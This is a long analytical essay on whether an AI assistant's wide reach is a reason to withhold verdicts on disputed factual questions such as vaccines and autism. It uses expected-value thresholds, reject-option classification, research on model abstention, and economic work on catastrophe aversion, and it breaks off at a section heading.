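# Whether an AI's mass reach multiplies the good of correct verdicts as much as the harm of wrong ones

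## The argument from scale and the symmetry objection

An AI assistant such as ChatGPT answers questions for a great many people, and it tends to answer the same question in much the same way each time. Suppose a million people ask one assistant whether vaccines cause autism. There is strong evidence that they don't, since large studies in several countries found no higher rate of autism among vaccinated children, but many people still believe in the link. The assistant can tell them all that vaccines do not cause autism, or it can let them draw their own conclusions.

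One argument for letting people judge some questions themselves is that if an AI assistant gives a wrong verdict, a million people would be wrong together. The reply is that a correct verdict would make just as many people right.

A *verdict* is an AI's stated conclusion that a disputed factual claim is true or false. A hedged conclusion, such as "almost certainly not", is still a verdict. *Withholding* means answering without a conclusion, whether the AI declines, lists people's views, or calls the matter uncertain. *Reach* is the number of people who receive answers from one AI system. *Baseline accuracy* is the share of users who already hold the true belief before they ask. The *adoption rate* is the share of users who accept the AI's verdict as their own belief.

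AI's reach has grown fast. CTV News reported that OpenAI had 900 million weekly users in late February 2026 and announced later that year that it had passed one billion active users. OpenAI's "DevDay 2026 Recap", published in September 2026, gave a figure of 1.2 billion weekly users. PPC Land, a marketing news site, reported in October 2026 that Alphabet, Google's parent company, counted more than one billion monthly users of its Gemini app. The two companies count over different periods and surely share many users, so their figures can't be added together. Most of these people never ask about vaccines, but one in a thousand of OpenAI's weekly users is 1.2 million people, so the million in the example is a modest assumption.

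### The argument in full

The argument from scale runs as follows:

1. One AI system answers the same disputed factual question for a great many people and gives nearly all of them the same verdict.
2. Some of its verdicts are wrong, and nobody can tell beforehand which ones.
3. Some users adopt the verdict, so the harm of a wrong verdict grows with reach.
4. The good of a correct verdict grows more slowly with reach than that harm does, or does not grow at all.
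5. Withholding avoids the harm and gives up only the good.

So the wider an AI's reach, the stronger its reason to withhold.

The first three premises can sound like the whole argument, and the fourth is easy to leave unstated. OpenAI (2025) comes close to the first three in the Model Spec, its public document on how its models should behave. "Like any system that interacts with hundreds of millions of users," the company writes, AI systems carry potential risks for harm. It gives incorrect medication dosages as an example of an error. The remedies it lists are avoiding factual mistakes, expressing uncertainty and giving people what they need to make informed decisions. It does not conclude that a widely used AI should withhold its verdicts.

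### What the symmetry objection denies

Critics who raise the symmetry objection accept the first three premises but reject premise 4, that the good of correct verdicts grows more slowly with reach than the harm of wrong ones. They hold that reach multiplies both by the same factor.

For example, suppose baseline accuracy is 70%, so that 700,000 of the million users already believe, correctly, that vaccines do not cause autism, and 300,000 do not. Suppose also that the adoption rate is 20%, whatever users believed before and whichever verdict the AI gives. A correct verdict then brings 60,000 people to the true belief, while a wrong one leads 140,000 to abandon it. With a billion users, those numbers rise to 60 million and 140 million. Both are a thousand times larger, but the ratio between them is still three to seven.

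The symmetry is therefore that scale multiplies the good and the harm by the same factor. The objection does not require one correct verdict to do as much good as one wrong verdict does harm. In this example it does less than half as much, because most users already had the right belief. That is a good reason to ask how often the AI has to be right before stating verdicts is better than withholding them, but it applies equally to an AI with a hundred users.

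Let *N* be the number of users an AI reaches, and let *v* be the average net good its verdicts do per user compared with withholding them. The total net good is *N* × *v*. Since *N* is always positive, changing it can change the size of the total but not its sign, so verdicts that do net harm across a billion users would also do net harm across a hundred.

A defender of restraint might answer that planting a false belief is worse than failing to remove one, just as injuring a patient is worse than failing to cure one. That may be true. Suppose each person the AI misleads counts ten times as much as each person it corrects. This lowers *v*, possibly below zero, in which case the AI should withhold its verdict. But it should then withhold it from a single user too, because the extra weight on harm lowers *v* regardless of the size of the audience.

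Reach gives developers a reason to take more care over being right. Checking an answer about vaccines takes about the same work whether ten people or ten million will read it, while the value of getting it right grows with every reader. So a developer with a billion users should spend far more on accuracy than one with a hundred. It doesn't follow that the AI should stay silent once the checking is done.

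### Which disputes the argument covers

Whether vaccines cause autism is a factual question that evidence can help answer. Whether a state should require vaccination for school is largely a question of value, since two people could agree on every medical fact and still weigh parents' freedom against other children's safety differently. Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, contrasting "do you favor carbon taxes?" with "is climate change occurring?"

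Their own study keeps to questions of value. They showed 7,434 Americans AI answers on 20 contested policy issues, including abortion and gun control, and asked how much each person approved. They were looking for the answer that people on both sides approve of as highly and as equally as possible. On 60% of the issues, the best of the eight kinds of answer they tried was a "balanced" one, with a short paragraph for each side. There is a strong case for listing views on questions like these, for reasons that have little to do with reach. Evidence alone cannot settle them, so an AI that takes no side is not withholding a finding from anyone.

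The method works less well for factual disputes. Stray and colleagues propose, as one defensible rule, that an answer should include a position when enough people hold it, regardless of how plausible it is in the abstract. That is a sensible way to represent people who disagree about abortion, but on vaccines it would give the claim that they cause autism its own paragraph wherever enough parents believed it. The researchers acknowledge this problem and reply that most factual disputes are probably about which sources to trust and how to read them. They also expect people on each side to rate misleading arguments from the other side lower, which should push answers toward the truth. They leave it to future work to test whether this happens, and whether readers then find the more factual arguments more persuasive than the weaker ones beside them.

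Political dispute also differs from scientific uncertainty. Physicists do not know what dark matter consists of, but the question is not politically disputed. Whether vaccines cause autism is loudly disputed in public, but researchers have little doubt that they do not. Politicians and economists both disagree about how a large rise in the minimum wage would affect employment. An AI that says "nobody knows yet" is accurate and holds nothing back when the evidence is split, but it misreports the evidence when only the public is split. The argument from scale matters most when the evidence favors an answer that many people reject and the AI could still be wrong.

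### How OpenAI's instructions changed

Companies that build assistants have to take some position on this, and OpenAI has publicly revised its own. *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024), which announced the first draft, includes the default "Don't try to change anyone's mind", under which the assistant should aim to inform, not influence. In OpenAI's example, a user brings up the idea that the Earth is flat, and the assistant ideally replies that scientists agree it is roughly a sphere. If the user insists, the assistant should drop the point and say that everyone is entitled to their own beliefs and that it isn't there to persuade. OpenAI marked as worse a reply that called the flat Earth a misconception at odds with well-established evidence.

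OpenAI was not sure of this rule and asked for comments on what responsibility a model has to avoid reinforcing misinformation, and on how to determine what is factual. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replied in *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, "If information changes someone's mind, that is a feature."

Mowshowitz also quotes a ranking of responses from the 2024 draft, from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer, a confident wrong answer. The order alone cannot settle when an AI should withhold an answer. That depends on how much better each response is than the next and how often the AI is right, not on how many people ask. OpenAI did want the assistant to adjust its hedging where a wrong answer could do major real-world harm, but that instruction applies to high-stakes questions, such as one about a drug dose, and does not mention audience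 size.

The company rewrote this part within a year. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) introduces a section called "Seek the truth together", which tells the assistant to avoid steering users with an agenda, to be objective by default and to give critical feedback when appropriate. In the October 2025 text, OpenAI tells the assistant to answer factual questions from reliable evidence, "emphasizing positions with the strongest scientific support". On most moral questions it should lay out the considerations without taking a stance, but where there is no valid opposing view, it should answer plainly and avoid "false neutrality". It should also not change its position just to agree with a user, an instruction that is hard to reconcile with the 2024 flat-Earth example.

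The largest change is in what counts as steering. The 2024 default was that the assistant should not aim to change the user's mind, which is an effect on the user, while the later text is about the assistant's own conduct. OpenAI now lists concealing relevant facts and refusing to engage with controversial topics among the ways an assistant can steer people, and it classes deliberately withholding information that would materially change a user's understanding as lying by omission. An assistant that gave vague answers about vaccines because the subject is sensitive would break these rules.

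Some of the old caution remains. The assistant may explain that a theory has no factual support, but it should not "try to persuade the user". When a topic has several perspectives, the assistant should give each one attention in proportion to both how widely it is accepted and how well the evidence supports it. Those two measures can conflict, and the instruction does not rank them. On the vaccine question, the text as a whole still favors stating a clear verdict without campaigning for it.

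OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list a further update, dated August 18, 2026, that clarifies how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises, as when someone asks *why* vaccines cause autism. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) adds that truthfulness and objectivity are defaults that only an explicit instruction can override. The company also promises there never to use its own system messages, the standing instructions it gives the model, to intentionally compromise objectivity in ChatGPT. It concedes that its models do not yet fully behave as the Model Spec prescribes. Most users presumably never override the defaults, so one company's choice of defaults shapes the answers nearly everyone gets, as premise 1 describes.

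### Could an AI avoid persuading anyone?

The 2024 wording suggests that an AI could avoid spreading errors by changing no minds, but Stray and colleagues argue in an appendix that such a machine would be "pathological". Some facts change people's minds, so an AI that must leave every mind unchanged would have to hide them, especially those most likely to change the user's view. If a parent believed that vaccines cause autism, the AI would have to hide the studies that looked for a link and found none. The researchers write that if one side has better arguments, those arguments "*should* persuade".

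This defeats a rule against all influence. It does not by itself defeat a rule against giving verdicts, because an AI could describe the vaccine studies accurately without drawing a conclusion. But a summary of the studies also changes minds, and a wrong summary would mislead a million readers just as a wrong verdict would. Anyone who objects to verdicts because of an AI's reach therefore has to explain why summaries are acceptable.

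### Where the symmetry might break

The calculation behind the symmetry objection assumes that the total effect is the average effect times the number of users, and that correct and wrong verdicts are equally persuasive. Either assumption could be false.

- Variance: when everyone hears the same verdict, people's mistakes no longer cancel out, and a society might accept a somewhat worse average outcome to avoid the chance of everyone being wrong at once.
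- Irreversibility: some false beliefs, or the actions people take because of them, may be harder to undo than a delay in learning the truth.
- Loss of dissent: if most people take their beliefs from one source, fewer will be left who disagree with it and could notice when it is wrong.
- A persuasive advantage: an AI may find it easier to convince people of truths than of falsehoods, or the reverse, so that its correct and wrong verdicts have different adoption rates.

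## Theory: when stating a verdict beats withholding it

If the symmetry objection is right, an AI's reach doesn't affect whether its verdicts do more good than harm. That depends on how often the AI is right, how many of its users were already right, and how much worse it is to mislead someone than to leave them mistaken. A short calculation shows how accurate the AI has to be.

### The expected-value model

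Suppose *N* users ask an AI about a disputed factual claim. A share *b* of them already hold the true belief (the baseline accuracy). The AI's verdict is right with probability *q*, and a share *d* of users adopt it (the adoption rate). Moving one person from the false belief to the true one does good *B*, and moving one person the other way does harm *H*.

A correct verdict can only help the users who were mistaken, since the rest already agree with it. There are *N*(1 − *b*) of them and a share *d* change their minds, so the good comes to *Nd*(1 − *b*)*B*. A wrong verdict can only hurt the users who had it right, and the harm comes to *NdbH*. Weighting each outcome by its probability gives the expected gain over leaving everyone's beliefs alone:

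*N* · *d* · [*q*(1 − *b*)*B* − (1 − *q*)*bH*]

Suppose an AI has a million users, 75% of whom would be right without its verdict, and 20% of users adopt whatever verdict it states. A correct verdict then corrects 50,000 people, and a wrong one misleads 150,000. If the AI is right 90% of the time, it corrects 45,000 people and misleads 15,000 on average. If the harm of misleading someone (*H*) equals the benefit of correcting someone (*B*), stating the verdict is worth a net 30,000 corrections. If *H* is three times *B*, the expected harm and benefit cancel.

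The symmetry objection is right that *N* multiplies the whole bracket and so can't change its sign. Less obviously, the same is true of the adoption rate, so a very persuasive AI has no more reason to withhold its verdicts than one that hardly anybody believes, provided that each is equally persuasive when right and when wrong.

### How accurate the AI has to be

Stating the verdict beats withholding it when the bracket is positive, which happens when

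*q* > *bH* / (*bH* + (1 − *b*)*B*)

In odds form, the rule is that the AI's odds of being right must exceed its users' odds multiplied by *H*/*B*. At a baseline accuracy of 75%, the users' odds are three to one. The AI then needs odds better than three to one (75% accuracy) if *H* equals *B*, and better than nine to one (90%) if *H* is three times *B*.

When *H* equals *B*, the threshold is *b*, so the AI need only be more accurate than its users. This is because people who adopt its verdicts replace their own accuracy of *b* with the AI's accuracy of *q*.

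| Users who already hold the truth | Threshold if *H* = *B* | Threshold if *H* = 3*B* | Threshold if *H* = 10*B* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 25% | 50% | 77% |
| 50% | 50% | 75% | 91% |
| 75% | 75% | 90% | 97% |
| 95% | 95% | 98% | 99.5% |

In the table, the case for restraint is strongest where the public is already right. If 95% of users hold the true belief and *H* is three times *B*, an AI that is right 97% of the time does net harm, because it can mislead far more people than it can correct. Where a false belief is common, an AI can be much less accurate and still do net good.

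### Chow's rule and confidence thresholds

A classifier, a program that sorts things such as medical scans into categories, will sometimes be badly wrong if it always answers. Engineers met this problem decades ago and gave classifiers the option of declining. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) surveys the many designs that followed. The usual setup has a penalty for a wrong answer, a smaller penalty for declining, and usually none for a correct answer.

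The best policy in this setup is Chow's rule (1970). Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues (2020) state it in *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* with a penalty of 1 for an error and *c* for declining. An answer that is right with probability *p* has an average penalty of 1 − *p*, so the classifier should answer only if *p* is greater than 1 − *c*. A threshold of 75% corresponds to a *c* of 0.25, and 90% to 0.10. Charoenphakdee and colleagues consider only values of *c* below one half. On a yes-or-no question, the likelier answer always has at least a 50% chance of being right, so a classifier with a higher *c* would never decline.

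In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that language models make up answers partly because most tests give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer. A model that guesses when unsure therefore outscores an otherwise identical one that says "I don't know". They propose telling the model to answer only if it is more than *t* confident, then giving one point for a correct answer and none for "I don't know", and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer.

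In the model here, the matching penalty is *bH* divided by (1 − *b*)*B*: the harm a wrong verdict does, relative to the good a correct one does. With *b* at 75%, the penalty is 3 if *H* equals *B* and 9 if *H* is three times *B*. Those penalties give thresholds of 75% and 90%, two of the values that Kalai and colleagues suggest. (Their preprint gives the penalty for 75% as 2, but their own formula gives 3, as does the later version in *Nature*.)

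Neither rule includes the number of people who receive the answer. In the later version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) say that the right penalty depends on context. A made-up meaning for an acronym does less harm than a made-up capacity limit for an elevator. But that difference is in the harm to each person who relies on the answer, and it would be just as large if only one person asked.

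Models do not always follow the threshold they are given. Kalai and colleagues gave four leading models of late 2025 (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5) 4,326 factual questions, each stating the scoring rule. The models declined more often as the threshold rose, but at penalties of 3 and 9, all four still scored worse than a model that always declined. The questions were about obscure facts, such as the years in which the Mexican leader Antonio López de Santa Anna was vice president, so the result shows how readily models guess, not how often they are right about vaccines.

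Smaller models seem to respond more to the wording of a prompt than to the stakes. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of small open models. At a threshold of 75%, adding a line that allowed only an answer or "I abstain" raised the average share of questions they declined from 20% to 91%. With that line, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% should have increased the share, but lowered it by less than one percentage point. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) reports a similar failure on three tests of varying difficulty. As the penalty for mistakes grew, models kept answering almost every question, even where the best policy was to decline most of them. A developer who wants an AI to state only verdicts that are at least 90% likely to be right therefore has to measure what it does or apply the threshold outside the model.

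### When benefits do not add up

The model assumes that correcting two people is worth twice as much as correcting one. That assumption fails when the outcome depends on whether enough people hold a belief.

Suppose a disease can spread in a town only if more than 5% of residents are unvaccinated, and 4% currently are. A correct verdict that lowers the figure to 3% prevents no outbreak, because the disease already couldn't spread, but a wrong one that raises it to 6% allows it to spread. An AI used by most residents could move the figure that far, while one used by only a few could not, so in this case wide reach does count against stating the verdict.

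But in a town where 6% are already unvaccinated, a correct verdict could stop the disease from spreading, and a wrong one would make an existing problem worse. Wide reach may well favor stating the verdict there. So premise 4 of the argument from scale, that good grows more slowly with reach than harm does, is sometimes true, but sometimes good grows faster. In both towns the important number is the share of the community that uses the AI. A million users scattered across the world may not change whether the disease spreads in any one community.

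The sum also fails if harm grows faster than the number of people misled, for example with its square.

### When accuracy or adoption changes

*N* also does not cancel if *q* depends on it. A developer with more users can pay for more checking and hears about more mistakes, which should raise *q*. But having more users also makes the developer a more attractive target for people who want to plant false claims for the AI to pick up, which could lower *q*. A defender of the argument from scale would need a general reason to expect the second effect to be larger, and I know of none.

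The adoption rate affects the threshold only if it differs between correct and wrong verdicts. Suppose users adopt correct verdicts twice as often as wrong ones, perhaps because true claims are easier to support with evidence. With *b* at 75% and *H* three times *B*, the penalty for a wrong verdict falls from 9 to 4.5, and the threshold falls from 90% to 82%. If users instead adopted wrong verdicts twice as often as correct ones, the penalty would be 18 and the threshold 95%. In both cases, the threshold does not depend on the number of users.

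### When the AI and its users make the same mistakes

So far the model has treated the AI's errors as independent of its users' errors, so users are as likely to be right on questions the AI gets wrong as on those it gets right. That is doubtful, since AIs learn from what people write.

In this model, verdicts are safer when the AI and its users make the same mistakes, because an AI can't mislead people into an error they already hold. Suppose the AI is right on 85% of questions and its users on 75%, and *H* is three times *B*. If their errors are independent, then out of every 100 verdicts that users adopt, about 21 correct someone, 11 mislead someone, and the rest change nothing. Each misled person counts three times as much as each corrected one, so the result is a net loss.

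Suppose instead that only 25% of users are right on the questions the AI gets wrong. Out of 100 adopted verdicts, fewer than 4 now mislead someone and about 14 correct someone. The difference is still 10, because adopters' accuracy still rises from 75% to 85%. But with fewer people misled, the result is a small net gain.

In the extreme case, the AI is right where everyone is right and wrong where everyone is wrong, so its verdicts change nobody's mind. They do no harm in the model, but they also correct no false beliefs, which was the benefit behind the symmetry objection. Mistaken users may also become more confident when the AI agrees with them, a likely harm that the model leaves out.

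Some evidence suggests that people and models err together. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) reports that changing a single word in an everyday reasoning problem could make it harder or easier for both. In *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models* (2026), people and most models gave average ratings above the neutral midpoint on a test of conspiracy belief. The models were also more prone than people to see correlations that weren't there. Neither result shows how far errors overlap on a question like vaccines and autism.

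In other cases the errors differ. *When Machines Get It Wrong* (2026) found that people endorsed myths about autism less often than the average model, 36.2% of the time against 44.8%. People were better at rejecting myths about feelings and abilities, such as that autistic people have no empathy, while models were better at rejecting some technical or widely debunked myths, such as that screen use causes autism. If an AI's users resembled these participants, the average model would fall short of the threshold on the myths as a whole even if *H* equaled *B*, though its verdict on screen use might still be worth stating.

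The threshold also changes if the developer knows how opinion divides on a particular question. Suppose 75% of users believe that vaccines do not cause autism, and the AI's verdict agrees with them. It can only move the other 25%. If the verdict is right, everyone it moves is better off. If it is wrong, the majority was wrong all along, and everyone it moves was in the minority that had the truth. The expected gain is

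*N* · *d* · 0.25 · [*qB* − (1 − *q*)*H*]

The threshold is now *H*/(*H* + *B*), which is 50% if *H* equals *B* and 75% if *H* is three times *B*. The division of opinion affects how many people the verdict moves, but not whether it is worth stating. The threshold is the same for a verdict that sides with the minority, with 0.75 replacing 0.25 in the calculation.

The higher thresholds in the table suit a general policy. A developer setting one knows how often the AI and its users are right, but not which of them is right on a given question. For a single question, *q* should already take account of what users believe. If most people reject a verdict, that can be evidence against it, though weaker evidence when they are following their party.

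### When withholding changes beliefs

The model assumes that withholding a verdict leaves beliefs alone, but answering "the matter is uncertain" may also change minds. Suppose that answer leads 2% of the users who believe the truth to abandon it. With *b* at 75%, *d* at 20% and *H* three times *B*, the threshold for stating a verdict falls from 90% to 81%, because withholding now does harm too. If the answer instead made mistaken users reconsider, the threshold would rise. Reach multiplies these effects as well, so *N* still cancels.

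People who get no verdict may also look for one elsewhere. If they all turn to another source and adopt its verdicts as often as they would the AI's, stating a verdict is better whenever the AI is more accurate than that source. Withholding a verdict on vaccines does little harm if a parent then asks a good pediatrician, but it may do a lot if the parent turns to an anti-vaccine forum.

### Not knowing how accurate the AI is

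The evidence on whether vaccines cause autism is strong enough that a careful AI's accuracy should be well above any plausible threshold for stating a verdict, so its exact accuracy hardly matters. As Charoenphakdee and colleagues point out, Chow's rule only requires knowing which side of the threshold a probability is on. If the threshold is 80%, the decision is the same whether the probability is 88% or 96%.

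The hard cases are those where *q* could be on either side of the threshold. The effect of a large minimum-wage rise on employment may be one. Suppose again that the threshold is 90%, with a million users and an adoption rate of 20%. If the AI has a 95% chance of being right, stating the verdict is worth 25,000 corrections on average. If the chance is really 85%, stating it does the same amount of net harm. A ten-point mistake about *q* can therefore turn a benefit into a harm, while a mistake about *N* changes only the size of the effect.

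The expected gain from stating a verdict depends only on the developer's average estimate of *q*, so being unsure of *q* is not in itself a reason to withhold. If 95% and 85% seem equally likely, the average is 90% and the two policies do equally well on average. But finding out which figure is right would let the developer state the verdict if it is 95% and withhold it if it is 85%, which is worth 12,500 corrections on average. With a thousand users it would be worth only 12 or 13, so wide reach is again a reason to spend more on checking.

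An AI's accuracy is hardest to measure on political disputes, because testers may disagree about the answer and can't just look it up as they would for a trivia question. If testers share a bias with the AI's training text, the AI will look more accurate than it is. Kalai and colleagues note that models repeat errors in their training data, although later training removes some common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

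Checking whether an AI agrees with itself catches only some of its mistakes. In their 2026 experiment, Kalai and colleagues had each model answer twice and decline if the answers were inconsistent. This reduced mistakes but also lost some correct answers. The check can catch a model that is guessing, but not one that gives the same wrong answer every time. Comparing different models has a similar weakness. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models often make the same mistakes, and that this is more common among the more accurate ones, so agreement among five leading models is weaker evidence than agreement among five independent experts.

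An AI's confidence is not a safe substitute for measured accuracy. Chow's rule assumes that the probabilities are correct. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that the rule no longer gives the best results when they are not, and proposes separate thresholds for different classes of data. Hendrickx and colleagues also point out that a single threshold assumes the machine's confidence is equally reliable everywhere. If an AI that reports 90% confidence is right 90% of the time about chemistry but only 75% of the time about crime statistics, it needs a stricter threshold for crime statistics.

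A correction made on one kind of question also does not always carry over to another. Moon adjusted models' confidence using one set of trivia questions, then applied a 75% threshold to a different set. This worked less well than simply letting the models abstain. Both sets were ordinary trivia, and the gap between trivia and political disputes is presumably larger.

### Stating a probability

An AI can also say how likely a claim is. An estimate of 85% is still a verdict, but the developer no longer has to choose one threshold for everybody.

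Suppose a user gains 1 by acting on a claim if it is true and loses 3 if it is false. Acting is worthwhile only if the claim is more than 75% likely to be true. The user asks about two claims, one 85% likely and the other 65% likely. If the AI answers "yes" to both and the user acts on both, the expected gain of 0.4 on the first cancels the expected loss of 0.4 on the second. If the AI gives the probabilities, the user acts only on the first and keeps the expected gain of 0.4. Someone with less to lose could reasonably act on both.

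Stating a probability works only if it is accurate and people use it. An AI that says 85% when it should say 65% leads the user into the same bad bet as a plain "yes". If users round 85% up to "yes", it works like an ordinary verdict, and if they take it to mean "nobody knows", it works like withholding one. Probabilities can also sound odd in conversation, as in Kalai and colleagues' example, "I'm 1/365 certain that Kalai's birthday is March 7th."

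One proposal is that a model should give the most useful answer in which it is confident enough. A model that doesn't know the exact date of an event might say "sometime in autumn" instead of "September 30". On a disputed question, a model that is only 70% sure of an effect's size may be 95% sure of its direction, and it can state the direction without guessing at the size.

Probabilities also make it less likely that everyone will act on the same mistake. When an AI puts a claim at 85%, people with little to lose may act on it while more cautious people wait, so only some people will have relied on the claim if it turns out to be false.

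## Theory: variance and aversion to errors shared by everyone

The calculations so far compare averages, which don't show whether people go wrong a few at a time or all at once. When a million people all ask one AI instead of a million different advisers, they are more likely to go wrong all at once.

### The same average with a wider spread

Suppose a million people each ask a different adviser whether vaccines cause autism, and everyone adopts the verdict they hear. Every adviser is right 95% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. About 50,000 people end up wrong. That number has a standard deviation (its typical distance from the average) of only 218, because the mistakes nearly average out.

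If all of them instead ask one AI that is also right 95% of the time, there is a 95% chance that it misleads nobody and a 5% chance that it misleads everyone. The average number of people misled is still 50,000, but the standard deviation is about 218,000. Errors that many people share because they relied on the same source are called *correlated errors*.

With *N* users and accuracy *q*, the standard deviation of the number of users advised correctly is √(*Nq*(1 − *q*)) for independent advisers and *N*√(*q*(1 − *q*)) for the single AI. The single AI's is larger by a factor of √*N*, so reach does affect the spread of outcomes. At 95% accuracy, independent advisers to a billion people would mislead about 50 million, with a standard deviation of about 7,000, while a single AI would mislead either nobody or all one billion.

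Economists have studied the same comparison with deaths instead of false beliefs. In *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe*, Rheinberger and Treich (2016) call one risk more catastrophic than another if both have the same average number of deaths but the first has a wider spread of possible death tolls. *Catastrophe aversion* is a preference for the narrower spread. It is a kind of *risk aversion*, the preference for a safer prospect over a riskier one whose average outcome is equal or somewhat better.

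Each user has a 5% chance of being wrong either way, so no user has a selfish reason to mind the difference. Anyone who objects to the single AI on these grounds must believe that it is worse for people to be wrong together than for the same number to be wrong separately.

### When the spread changes the decision

If misleading a million people is exactly 20 times as bad as misleading 50,000, the spread makes no difference. The spread matters if harm grows faster than the number of people misled. For example, if harm grows with the square of that number, misleading twice as many people does four times the harm. Independent advisers then do about 2.5 billion units of harm (50,000 squared). The AI has a 5% chance of doing a trillion units (a million squared), which averages 50 billion, or 20 times as much.

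But a developer can't supply a million independent advisers, so it must choose between stating the verdict and withholding it. Withholding leaves people with the beliefs they already have. If 40% of users hold the false belief, 400,000 people stay wrong for certain, which is 160 billion units of harm. Stating the verdict does much less, 50 billion. If only 20% hold the false belief, withholding does less harm, 40 billion units, although it leaves 200,000 people wrong, four times the average when the verdict is stated. The two options do equal harm when about 22% of users hold the false belief (the square root of 0.05).

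More generally, if harm grows as the number of mistaken people raised to the power γ, stating the verdict is better when the share of users already mistaken exceeds (1 − *q*)^(1/γ).

| AI's accuracy | Crossover if harm grows with the number | Crossover if it grows with the square | Crossover if it grows with the cube |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 32% | 46% |
| 95% | 5% | 22% | 37% |
| 99% | 1% | 10% | 22% |
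| 99.9% | 0.1% | 3% | 10% |

Aversion to shared error therefore raises the standard an AI has to meet, sometimes by a lot, but an accurate enough AI can still meet it. A careful AI's chance of being wrong about whether vaccines cause autism is surely below 1%, so under the squared rule it should state its verdict if a tenth of its users believe that they do.

The number of users again makes no difference to the comparison. With a hundred users, 20 of them mistaken, withholding the verdict does 400 units of harm and giving it does an average of 500, the same ratio as with a million users. So the argument from scale needs more than the assumption that harm grows with the square of the number of people mistaken.

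The argument can still hold if the AI reaches a large enough share of a society. Suppose 20% of a country holds the false belief, and harm grows with the square of the number of mistaken people. A share *a* of the population adopts the AI's verdict, and people are equally likely to adopt it whatever they believed before. A correct verdict lowers the mistaken share to 0.2(1 − *a*), and a wrong one raises it to *a* + 0.2(1 − *a*). For an AI that is right 95% of the time, the expected harm falls until *a* reaches 43%, then rises, and exceeds the harm of withholding the verdict once *a* passes about 86%.

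This is a defensible version of premise 4. Past a certain point, the more people believe an AI, the more reason it has to withhold its verdict. But 86% of a country is a very high threshold. At the 20% adoption rate used earlier, even an AI that every resident consulted would have an *a* of only 20%, and stating the verdict would reduce expected harm by 23%.

### Is it worse to be wrong together?

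All of this depends on whether harm grows faster than the number of people harmed. Some cases suggest that it does. The US president and vice president do not travel together, because losing both at once would be worse than losing each on a different day. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, whom Rheinberger and Treich quote, compares a certainty of 200 deaths with a one-in-a-million chance of 200 million deaths. The expected number of deaths is the same, but Sunstein would give the second priority, because losing most of a country is far more than a million times as bad as losing 200 people.

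Other cases point the opposite way. The economist Thomas Schelling imagined a family of four choosing among four planes, one of which is defective, without knowing which. Each person's chance of survival is the same however they divide up, but if they fly together, they will almost certainly all live or all die, leaving nobody to grieve. Whether a shared fate is worse depends on what the people do for one another.

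There is little survey evidence for catastrophe aversion, and in most of the studies that Rheinberger and Treich review, people leaned the other way. When researchers asked 222 people about the London Underground, 67% thought that 25 to 30 deaths in separate accidents were worse than the same number in one accident, and 20% thought the single accident was worse. A study of choices about road accidents estimated γ at 0.84. Someone with that γ would rate the expected harm from the single AI about 38% lower than the expected harm from independent advisers.

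These answers are an unreliable guide, though. In an experiment on a disease expected to kill 600 people, 72% of participants chose the safe program when the researchers described the results as lives saved, but 78% chose the gamble when they described the same results as deaths. A γ below 1 may also reflect numbness to large numbers more than a considered view that each additional death matters less. All these people were judging deaths, so their answers may not apply to false beliefs.

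Slovic, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1984) argue in *Modeling the Societal Impact of Fatal Accidents* that no formula based only on the number of deaths can capture what an accident does to society, partly because accidents also signal future trouble. Squaring the number of people an AI misleads has the same flaw. A wrong verdict that reaches a hundred people but exposes a fault in how the developer chose the training data may matter more than one that misleads thousands about something trivial.

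### Fairness and the expected-deaths objection

Keeney (1980), in *Equity and Public Risk*, found that avoiding catastrophes conflicts with sharing risk fairly. If a hundred people face danger, one particular person could die for certain, or each could face an independent 1% chance of dying. Both options average one death. The second is fairer, but it has a 26% chance of killing two or more people. Keeney proved that anyone who consistently prefers a more equal balance of risks must be willing to gamble on the total number of deaths, which is the opposite of catastrophe aversion.

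Hammerton and colleagues (1982) put this kind of choice to people in *Technical Note—Equity and Public Risk*, and most accepted the certain death. Rheinberger and Treich report that 100 of 118 did so, but that 42 of 53 people preferred the gamble in a later attempt.

Keeney's proof assumes that each person's risk is independent, but this doesn't hold for people who rely on one AI. A similar conflict still arises. If 20% of users hold the false belief, withholding the verdict leaves them wrong for certain to protect everyone else from a 5% risk. If the AI states the verdict and everyone adopts it, they all have the same 5% chance of being wrong. Someone who cares about sharing risk fairly has a reason to favor stating it, even if that widens the spread of possible outcomes.

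A blunter objection is that catastrophe aversion can favor the option with more expected deaths. Suppose one in every thousand people who hold a false medical belief die because of it. With a million users, 20% of them mistaken, withholding the verdict results in 200 deaths. Stating it results in 50 on average, but the squared rule still favors withholding it because stating it carries a 5% chance of 1,000 deaths.

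A defender can answer that people buy insurance, accepting a worse average result to avoid ruin. That answer is fair if 1,000 deaths would ruin something that 200 would not, such as a hospital system with limited capacity. Otherwise, it is hard to see what benefit would justify the extra 150 expected deaths.

Most standard ways of adding up welfare don't depend on the spread. Rheinberger and Treich show that this is true of both utilitarianism and ordinary cost-benefit analysis. Formulas that do depend on it are awkward because people whom a policy doesn't touch can affect whether the policy is good. The squared rule for a whole country has this feature, since whether the AI should answer its own users depends partly on how many other people are mistaken.

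### Caution without squared harm

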